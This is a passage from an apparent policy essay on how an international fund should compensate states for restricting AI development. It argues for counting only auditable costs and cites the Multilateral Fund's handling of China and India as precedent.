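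One argument for counting only auditable losses is that a government making a claim has an incentive to inflate its growth forecast. It can do so without spending anything, and it knows more about its own plans than the payers do. Once the fund accepted one such forecast, other governments would submit theirs, and the payers would lose the predictable budget that helped win donors over to the formula in 1990.

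A fund that counts wider losses should also count wider gains. If it pays for the productivity that users lose, it should deduct the wages of people who keep jobs that AI would have taken, and the avoided harm from accidents and crimes that more powerful models would have caused. The largest deduction would be the state's own gain in safety, which could push its net claim below zero. The fund could avoid this problem by leaving out both the losses and the gains, but it could not fairly count only the losses.

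Counting only auditable losses is the better rule for the formula, though an auditable figure can still be a poor measure of what a state loses. Invoices can prove the cost of retired chips, new monitoring equipment and retraining, but these may be only a small part of what the state gives up. Lost profit is larger and depends on a forecast, so the fund should accept it only for a short term and check the developer's actual earnings afterwards. If the payers need to offer more to win a state's consent, they can negotiate an extra sum, as the Multilateral Fund did with China and India. They should record it separately from the calculated costs, or the next claimant will claim the same amount as an incremental cost.
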